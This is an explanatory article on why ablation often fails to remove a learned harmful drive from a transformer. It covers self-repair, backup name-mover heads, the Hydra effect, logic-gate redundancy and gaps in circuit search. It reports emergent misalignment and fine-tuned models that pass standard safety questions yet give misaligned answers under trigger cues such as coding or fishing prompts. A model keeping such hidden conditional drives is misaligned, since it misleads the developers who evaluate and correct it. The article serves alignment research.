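# Self-repair and redundant pathways as obstacles to removing a learned drive by ablation

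## Ablation, learned drives and the parts of a transformer

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network, either to learn what the part does or to get rid of something it does. A researcher picks a component (such as an attention head or a single neuron), replaces its output with an uninformative value while the network runs, and compares the network's behaviour before and after. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions.

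Suppose someone finds a component in a language model that seems to carry an unwanted drive, such as a drive to give users harmful advice. They ablate it, and the model gives harmful advice almost as often as before. The component may never have mattered, in which case the search went wrong, or it may have mattered and another part of the network produced the behaviour once it was gone.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters, a later one increased its contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant, and they suspect that more important components are more likely to be backed up in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare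 this to an OR-gate, which stays on as long as either of its two inputs is on. If the effect is weak because the component is unimportant, the researcher should drop it and search elsewhere, but if another component is compensating, they should keep the first on the list and look for the other.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. When the model runs on a text, it computes a second set of numbers, the activations, which depend on the text. Ordinary ablation changes the activations but not the weights.

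A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the text. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, and the next layer works from the new total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself; layers communicate by adding to it ("writing") and taking input from it ("reading"). Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. Two layers can add the same information in different places, which is one way a drive can survive the loss of a component.

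Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one token scores the tokens up to that point, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from them and adds the mix to the current token's vector. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, each handling only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the heads and works on one token's vector at a time. Its units are neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each neuron as detecting some pattern in the vector and writing a fixed vector of its own in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

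Layer normalisation rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before each layer reads it and again before the output. It does this by dividing the vector by a measure of its spread. This divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component's contribution slightly rescales all the others.

At the end the model multiplies the last token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which holds one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. In symbols, leaving out the learned constants:

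logits = Norm(e + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L) · W_U

where e is the token's starting vector, the a's and m's are what the attention and MLP layers added, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Logits have no absolute scale; adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Researchers therefore often report a logit difference, the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens. A stock test sentence runs "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" measures how firmly the model prefers the right answer.

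### Removing a drive and suppressing it

A learned drive is a disposition acquired in training that pushes behaviour towards some outcome across many situations. The term does not imply that the model experiences anything. A harmful drive would tilt many unrelated conversations towards harm, rather than just produce one memorised harmful answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a general reason to expect such dispositions: training favours internal patterns, including motivations, that lead to the behaviour that gets them selected. Emergent misalignment is a much-studied example. After fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, a model's output may also include praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

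Getting rid of a drive can mean removing it, so that the network no longer contains what produced the behaviour, or suppressing it, so that the drive remains but doesn't show. This distinction is clearest in research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular training data. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression. Their ideal is the model that retraining without that data would have produced. The equivalent for a drive would be a model whose training never instilled it, but developers seldom have one to compare against.

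Removing a drive requires changing the weights, because they hold what the model learned in training. Suppression can act on the prompt, the activations or the output. An ablation applied only while the model runs is therefore suppression, even if it silences the behaviour completely, because the drive returns when the ablation stops. Editing the weights does not guarantee removal either. Ren and colleagues review findings that many methods designed to remove knowledge behave in practice as if they only suppressed it, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks levels of forgetting. At the lowest level, the model no longer produces the unwanted output under standard prompts, though an adversarial prompt may recover it. At the highest,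 the forgetting holds even against someone with full access to the weights.

Experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) show how far apart these rungs can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, but none were when the user mentioned a road trip. This model may have learned only a narrow, fish-related drive, with no general one to remove. Another experiment therefore bears more directly on removal. It began with models trained on insecure code, which does produce the general drive, and then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, as a developer might to fix the problem. These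 models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained coding cues, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. These were repairs by training, not ablations, but an ablation checked only on standard questions could fail in the same way.

### What goes in place of the removed value

Later layers still read the residual stream after a component is ablated, so the researcher has to choose what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation, the simplest choice, uses a vector of zeros. This is questionable because zero is not the default value for most components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for the model, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation unprincipled except for units that are zero by default. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs.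 Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input, which is realistic but noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 alternative prompts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that least disturbs the model's predictions on the task.

Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation on the grounds that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later layers needed, and it can also "spoof" those layers by making one input look like another or by conflicting with information from other components. Damage from spoofing doesn't reflect how much the component mattered. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resampling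 and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. All four methods withhold the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss under the other three to spoofing.

Zero ablation and the gentler methods can each mislead a researcher trying to remove a drive. A zero ablation may abolish the behaviour by disrupting the model generally, and ruling that out requires a random control (the same edit on a random component of matched size). Mean ablation is gentler, but if every prompt in the reference set excites the drive, the component's average output also contains the drive, and the ablation puts it back. Optimal ablation is even more prone to this problem because it picks the constant that best preserves the model's original predictions, which on such prompts are the unwanted behaviour. The replacement values should come from neutral prompts that resemble the test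 prompts but lack whatever triggers the drive.

### Projecting out a direction

A head or a layer usually does several jobs, and ablating all of it is crude if the drive occupies only part of its output. A common hypothesis holds that models encode a feature as a direction in activation space, or as a subspace, meaning several independent directions taken together. Let v be a vector of length one pointing along the direction, and h an activation vector. The dot product h·v (multiply matching entries and add up) gives the amount of h that lies along v, and subtracting that amount removes it:

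h′ = h − (h·v)v

In two dimensions, take h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with v is zero, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. To remove a subspace, one repeats this for each of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it. This is zero ablation along a single line, so it has the same problem as other zero ablations. Ferrando and colleagues give the more general form, which then adds another input's component along v.

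The direction is usually computed as a difference of average activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one, averages these differences over the pairs and scales the result to length one. The paper cautions that the direction may also encode any differences in content or style between the two kinds of answer.

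Applying the formula to activations means computing it every time the model runs, whereas the weights need to be edited only once. A matrix that writes to the residual stream can only add combinations of certain fixed vectors, so projecting v out of each of those vectors prevents the matrix from writing along v. Editing everything that writes to the stream in this way is equivalent to projecting v out of the activations at every step, but any component left unedited can still write along v.

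Removing a direction from a model's activations can be much more effective than removing it from the weights added in fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier experiments on a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Projecting one direction out of its activations lowered the rate to 0.25% when done at every layer and to 4% when done at a single layer. The misalignment had come from an adapter, a small set of extra weights added in fine-tuning. Projecting the same direction out of the adapter's weights lowered the rate only to 13%, probably because what remained of the adapter still caused the original weights downstream to write in that direction.

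### Direct and total effect

A transformer computes its logits from a sum of its components' outputs, so we can calculate how much each component's own output adds to a token's logit. McGrath and colleagues use this to define two effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in the output when every later component is held at its value from the intact run. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation experiment measures, is the change when later components are allowed to change too. The direct effect on a token's logit equals the change in the ablated component's output multiplied by the token's unembedding column, with the layer normalisation divisor held fixed.

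Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example with an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If that logit is 3.0 in the intact model, ablating the head with everything later frozen lowers it to 2.5, a direct effect of −0.5. If the later components are instead allowed to respond and the logit ends at 2.8, the total effect is −0.2, because those components have restored 0.3.

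Without self-repair, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because a component usually feeds later components as well as writing to the output. A large direct effect with a small total effect therefore favours the second reading of the failed ablation, that something compensated for the loss. When both effects are small, they are weaker evidence for the first reading than they might seem. A component can act entirely through later layers, and anything it writes at an earlier token has no direct effect, because only the last token's vector becomes the prediction. If a second component feeds those same layers, the first component's contribution will not show up in either measure.

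Both measures also concern a single next token on a single prompt, while a drive affects whole answers across many prompts. Researchers can average logit differences over a varied set of prompts, or count how often a behaviour appears in sampled answers, as Dubiński and colleagues did with 100 answers to each question. These counts capture only total effects, so they are not enough to distinguish an unimportant component from one whose loss the network has compensated for.

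## Why cutting one of several sufficient causes shows little effect

Suppose two attention heads can each push a model towards a harmful answer. In the intact model, head A adds 3 units to the logit difference in favour of that answer, and head B adds nothing. When A is ablated, B adds 2.4 units. Ablating A alone therefore reduces the logit difference by only 0.6 units and ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating both reduces it by 3. A researcher who ablated the heads one at a time and added up the effects would account for only a fifth of the drive.

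These numbers are hypothetical, but real models show the same pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, ablating three heads that supply the right name in the Mary-and-John task reduces the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because backup heads compensate.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablation studies usually count C as a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation around the same idea in 1973. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers assume this theory and so inherit its problems.

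In a standard problem case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had been missing, so by the but-for test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, when several causes act together and each is sufficient. If Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed, they call it preemption.

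Heads A and B are a case of preemption, because B writes nothing while A is present. They would be a case of overdetermination if both always wrote 3 units into a later neuron that passes on at most 3. Ablating either head alone would then leave the neuron's output unchanged, while ablating both would reduce it by 3 units.

Mueller expects preemption to be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others start to matter. Finding overdetermining causes may require a search over combinations, since ablating any one of them alone shows little effect. Mueller also holds that a simple ablation will reveal the preempting cause, but that depends on the backup being imperfect. Ablating head A has an effect only because B falls 0.6 units short of the full 3.

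How much this matters depends on how redundant networks are, and Mueller thinks they are very redundant. Engineers can delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Mueller also suggests that networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. One-at-a-time ablation would then miss those kinds systematically, which is a more serious problem than missing a few causes for the sake of a quick search. Effects in a network are a matter of degree, so a redundant component often still shows a small one, but researchers tend to keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 unit, they would discard both heads A and B, although together the two heads account for the whole drive.

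The evidence for strict overdetermination is thinner than the evidence for preemption. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstration of it in a large language model and noted that the contributions of several causes to one effect usually add up, so each cause remains visible. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) comes closer, in a language model with an unusual MLP layer whose units compute explicit logical operations. Ablating one of these units changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, but ablating a block of them did more damage than the single ablations combined. The paper interprets the single-unit result as "redundancy, not irrelevance".

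The best evidence from ordinary models comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Yavuz tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. He selected 12 neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the neurons' activations with those from the one-step question, whose answer is Simba. Replacing all 12 switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the switch alone.

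This is still weaker than overdetermination. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. When a dozen neurons each have a small effect in the same direction, more than one combination of them can be enough to change the answer. Separate sufficient subsets were more common where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results. So far, the results fit Mueller's remark that causes in networks mostly add up.

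### Dividing the effect between the heads

The interaction is the part of a joint ablation's cost that the separate ablations leave unexplained. For heads A and B:

interaction = joint cost − cost of A − cost of B = 3 − 0.6 − 0 = 2.4

A positive interaction means that each head at least partly compensates for the loss of the other. The interaction would be zero if the two heads worked independently. If the behaviour needed both heads, ablating either one would cause a drop of 3, ablating both would still cause a drop of 3, and the interaction would be −3.

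Gong and colleagues extend the definition to larger sets, where the effect of removing a set is the sum of the single effects, pairwise interactions, three-way interactions and so on within it. Testing pairs can mislead, just as testing single components can. Suppose any one of three heads can supply all 3 units. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so the whole effect of removing all three lies in the three-way interaction, and a researcher who tested every pair would find nothing.

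The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each component a single number: the effect of removing it, averaged over every order in which the components could be removed. With two heads, A and B, there are two orders. Removing A first has an effect of 0.6, and then removing B has an effect of 2.4. Removing B first has an effect of 0, and then removing A has an effect of 3. A therefore gets (0.6 + 3)/2 = 1.8 and B gets (2.4 + 0)/2 = 1.2. These values add up to the full effect of 3 units, whereas the single-ablation effects of 0.6 and 0 add up to only 0.6.

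With two components, a component's Shapley value is the effect of ablating it alone plus half of the interaction: 0.6 + 1.2 for A, and 0 + 1.2 for B. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this formula as an approximation for many heads, adding half of each pairwise interaction that involves the head and leaving out interactions among three or more. It applies the formula to the entropy of the heads' attention, not to ablation effects. For the three interchangeable heads, the approximation would give each head 0, while the true value is 1 each.

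Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for real models. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) notes that they require 2^N evaluations for N heads, or about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The paper therefore samples orders of removal, and one of its shortcuts is to stop each order once fewer than half of the heads remain. This saves a lot of computation but could miss a backup that matters only after most of the heads have been removed.

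The Shapley value has the advantage of giving B some credit, but the 1.2 units are easy to misread. B contributes nothing in the intact model and will supply 2.4 units once A is gone, and 1.2 is the average of the two. For someone planning a removal, the list of effects of removing components together is more useful than this average.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these arrangements as logic gates. Several components feed a later one, and the type of gate states how their inputs combine. Let x and y be 1 if two heads are present and 0 if a researcher has ablated them, and let ReLU be the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. A simplified version of their toy model is then:

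- AND: ReLU(x + y − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- ADDER: ReLU(x + y)

With both heads present, the AND, OR and ADDER gates output 1, 1 and 2. With one head ablated, AND outputs 0, while OR and ADDER both output 1. With both ablated, all three output 0. The overdetermined version of the two-head example is an OR gate. The original version is a lossy OR gate, because B makes up only part of what A supplied.

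Real components are unlikely to fit these types this neatly, so Chen and colleagues checked the idea on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task. They sorted the model's edges (connections from one component to another) into the three types and removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had much more effect than removing one. The inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads doing the same job, as one would expect if they are substitutes for each other, while those of an AND gate typically came from heads doing different jobs.

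### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Which components a researcher finds depends on the direction of the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda start from a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. In "noising", the researcher copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. This tests whether a component is necessary. In "denoising", the researcher copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour, which tests whether a component is sufficient.

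When both inputs to an OR gate are active in the clean run, corrupting either one alone changes nothing because the other keeps the gate on, so both look irrelevant. In the corrupted run, both inputs are off, so restoring either one turns the gate on and reveals its effect. With an AND gate, corrupting either input turns the gate off and reveals its effect, but restoring one input does nothing while the other remains corrupted. Both corrupting and restoring can identify the inputs of an ADDER gate.

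Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" only when both words are present. Corrupting one component at a time reveals both words, the head and the neuron. Restoring one component at a time reveals only the neuron, because restoring the head's output has no effect while "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already includes the result of the earlier steps.

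Restoring does not solve the problem of redundancy for head B, because B's activation in the clean run, where A is present, is 0. Copying that 0 into the corrupted run restores nothing. Restoring finds the inputs of an OR gate only if they are active in the clean run, and a dormant backup is not. Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this result: in the intact model, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, and differ only after the primary component is removed. Mueller suggests also injecting high activations into inactive components. This could show that B can produce the behaviour, but not that it would do so in A's absence.

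Restoring a component can also overstate its role. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any single carrier of some information is enough to change the output, but ablating any single carrier is not. It also cites earlier work in which patching a subspace changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the unpatched model does not use. A successful restoration is therefore a reason to include a component in a joint ablation, which is still needed to test whether the model relies on it.

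### What automated searches recover

Researchers often use an algorithm to search for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections (edges) that performs a task. ACDC, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), works backwards from the output. It corrupts one edge at a time, and if the output changes by less than a set threshold, it permanently deletes that edge before testing the next.

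Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their circuit-finding algorithm, on a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. When ACDC corrupted one head's edge, the output did not change, so ACDC deleted that edge. Corrupting the other edge then switched the gate off, so ACDC kept it. The resulting circuit performs the task but contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of the search. A second method, which learns a mask over components, also found one input. A third, which ranks components by gradients, found neither, because when both heads are on, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1 and the gradient is zero. Conmy and colleagues thought that many easy fixes existed and that explaining real models was more urgent.

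Chen and colleagues later worked out what each family of methods recovers in each direction. Their results for a gate with two inputs are as follows.

| Method | Direction | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (such as ACDC) or learned mask | Corrupting | both | one | both |
| Gradient estimate | Corrupting | both | none | both |
| Greedy search or learned mask | Restoring | one | both | both |
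| Gradient estimate | Restoring | none | both | both |

Most circuit searches use only corruption. Chen and colleagues searched in both directions on GPT-2 small and combined the results, on three tasks and with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits reduced task performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by corruption alone. The gap was largest for the gradient method, as expected from the table. The corruption-only searches also returned circuits that varied more across random seeds, which is consistent with an arbitrary choice among OR inputs.

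The combined circuits were not noticeably better at performing the tasks by themselves, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show they are superior. That concession is fair if the aim is to explain a behaviour, but the damage done by cutting the circuit is more relevant to removing it, and the combined search did better on that measure.

### Explaining a behaviour and stopping it

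Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour includes every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest set of cuts that stops the behaviour includes every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one input of each AND gate.

Suppose five heads feed an OR gate that drives harmful answers. Any one head is enough to produce the behaviour, so a circuit containing only that head could reproduce the model's output perfectly, but stopping the behaviour requires cutting all five. With an AND gate, the behaviour needs all five heads, so cutting any one stops it. In the two-head example, A alone reproduces all 3 units, but cutting A leaves 2.4.

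Even an accurate circuit for a drive may therefore omit components that a developer would have to remove to eliminate the drive. The search that finds the circuit can succeed with one sufficient pathway, and if it rewards small circuits, it favors leaving out a second. The model could then still have the drive after the developer removes every component in the circuit.

The derivation assumes clean gates that feed directly into the output. In a real model, the smallest set to cut also depends on how much of the drive must be removed. If the harmful answer appeared only with a lead of at least 2.5 units, cutting A alone would stop it, since B supplies only 2.4. But the margin would be just 0.1 units, so a prompt that favoured the harmful answer slightly more could bring it back.

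### Whether a component can be a cause if its loss changes nothing

Someone might object that a component is not a cause if ablating it changes nothing, and that calling it redundant only protects a favoured hypothesis from a failed test.

The objection equates being a cause with being necessary, but there are good reasons to distinguish them. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) considers two people who each give the same man a lethal dose of poison. Both cause his death, although neither dose is necessary. If each instead gives half a lethal dose, both are still causes, although neither dose is sufficient. Dyrkolbotn therefore proposes to understand a cause as something that contributes to the outcome. *Representation in large language models* (2025), discussing interpretability experiments, likewise argues that each of several sufficient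 causes plays a causal role even though the outcome would have been the same without it.

A well-known legal test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. If Jane and Julie each give someone a lethal dose of poison, the test correctly counts both as causes. But if Jane gives half a lethal dose and Julie a full one, the test excludes Jane, because any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which is enough without Jane's. Dyrkolbotn thinks that Jane still contributed, and notes that otherwise we would have to decide exactly how much poison it takes to count as a cause.

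The computer scientist Joseph Halpern offers a more formal remedy, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains with a loan application. A lender turns Alice down because of her gender and so never runs the credit check, which she would have failed. Had she been a man, the lender would have run the check and still refused the loan, so her gender seems to make no difference. Halpern holds part of the situation fixed as it actually was, here the fact that no check failed, and then changes her gender. Under that condition, the refusal depends on her gender.

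For the two heads, this means holding B at its actual value of 0 while ablating A. The score drops from 3 to 0, so A is a cause. The previous section called this drop A's direct effect. In the overdetermined version, holding B at its actual value of 3 would hide A's role again, so one has to remove both heads. Halpern's definition counts them as parts of a joint cause.

The objection is right that a null result is not evidence of redundancy by itself, and anyone who claims that a component is redundant should be able to name a set in which its removal makes a difference. It is also right that head B writes nothing in the intact model and so contributes nothing to the harmful answer there. But removing the drive still requires cutting B, because once A is ablated, B supplies all that remains of the drive.

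## Measuring how much of an ablation the network restores

The two-head example came with its numbers supplied. In a real model, a researcher has to measure how much of a removed component's contribution the rest of the network restores. Rushing and Nanda do this with a subtraction:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Both effects are changes in the logit of the correct next token. In Rushing and Nanda's earlier example, with a direct effect of −0.5 and a total effect of −0.2, self-repair is 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed. If the total effect were +0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, which is more than the head contributed, and the model would predict the token better without the head. If the total effect were −0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. They call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

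The subtraction gives only a net figure. If some later components restore 0.4 while others lose 0.4 because they depended on the head, the measured self-repair is zero.

Percentages also become meaningless when the direct effect is small. A head with a direct effect of −0.01 and a total effect of −0.2 has a self-repair of −1,900%. Rushing and Nanda found that such extreme values badly skew an average. They therefore focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. When they reported a percentage, they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

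McGrath and colleagues reach the restored amount by addition. They record what each later layer contributes to the logit before and after the ablation, and sum the changes:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (contribution after − contribution before)

The two methods agree as long as the layer normalisation divisor stays fixed, because any change in a logit must then come from a change in some component's output. Rushing and Nanda let the divisor change and count its effect as part of self-repair. Adding up the changes takes more bookkeeping than subtracting, but it also shows which layers responded.

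### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed the effect in the Mary-and-John task, formally called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs the task. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

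Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that one name has appeared twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from the repeated name. Three late heads, the "name movers", then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two more late heads, the "negative name movers", attend to the same name and lower its logit.

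Most jobs in the circuit were done by several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name belongs at the end of the sentence, but not which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

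Wang and colleagues then measured the direct effects again in the ablated model. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and they named eight of them "backup name movers". That number depends partly on their selection rule, which they describe as arbitrary. They kept heads whose effect exceeded 2% and that did not already belong to another group. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers, but two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to the repeated name but writes against it.

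A further test suggests that the list of 26 heads, backups included, is incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the remaining logit differences. If the circuit were complete, the two results should stay close whichever heads were removed. The results were close for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, so testing only whole groups would have missed them.

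### Where the missing logits came from

Gong and colleagues measured the same circuit again in 2026, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, which is 11% of its original value. They also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after the removal. In the table, "everything else" is the total minus the heads' contributions, and the figures are rounded.

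| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The direct effect of the removal is −2.52 and the total effect is −0.28, so the network restored 2.24, or 89% of the loss. On these figures, the backups supplied only about half of the restored amount, although Gong and colleagues attribute the small total effect to them. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose combined effect had been against the right name and was now in its favour. These heads include the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that the negative name movers became less negative after the ablation, and that one of them started to support the right name.

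Gong and colleagues tested in two ways whether the backups affect the behaviour or only become more active. Ablating the backups and the name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so nearly half of the joint damage came from interaction. They also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups couldn't respond. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because other components made up some of the loss.

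The backups also compensate gradually. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25% instead of removing them, the backups' output grew at every step, by 15% in total. Over the same range, the damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.104. Neither measure grew much for random heads. A developer who only weakens a component should therefore expect some compensation too.

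Whether a head counts as a backup depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated. Similarly, a head that looks inactive on the prompts used to test for a drive may already be carrying that drive on other prompts.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

The circuit in GPT-2 small could have been peculiar to one small model and one artificial task. McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 unfinished factual statements as prompts, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played.

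For each prompt, they first recorded how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the logit of the model's most likely token. They then resample-ablated one layer and recorded all the layers' contributions again, once for each of the 15 replacement prompts. The ablated layer's average contribution was close to zero, but it varied so much between replacements that averaging over one or two would not have been enough.

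In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution substantially. The other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call the increase in the other attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They concede the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head grows and the replacement is usually incomplete.

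Over the full set of prompts, a layer's total effect was usually smaller than its direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. Ranking layers by ablation effect would therefore give a considerably different order from ranking them by what they contribute in the intact model.

The amount of compensation depended on depth. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct contribution to restore. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where the attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the compensation was quite predictable from the direct effect, with a linear fit explaining 92% of the variance, but on average it did not fully make up for the loss. It came almost entirely from MLP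 layers that had been suppressing the answer, so most of the compensation at layer 23 is not the Hydra effect in the narrow sense.

Later layers can respond to an ablation in an orderly way even when the two measures of importance match poorly. If later layers cancel most of an ablation's effect, the remaining effect is small, and modest variation between prompts can obscure how it relates to the layer's original contribution.

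Wang and colleagues had guessed that networks compensate for ablations because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to manage without them. But the Chinchilla model compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, and a developer cannot expect to avoid the problem simply by training without it. McGrath and colleagues say that this result disproves the guess, though dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

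The 70% in Chinchilla and the 89% in GPT-2 small are not directly comparable. McGrath and colleagues ablated a whole attention layer and measured the logit of one token, while Gong and colleagues removed three chosen heads and measured the difference between the logits of two names. The definition of "direct effect" also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues froze the later attention heads but let the MLP layers respond, so their direct effect would include any compensation by MLP layers.

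### Single heads on ordinary text

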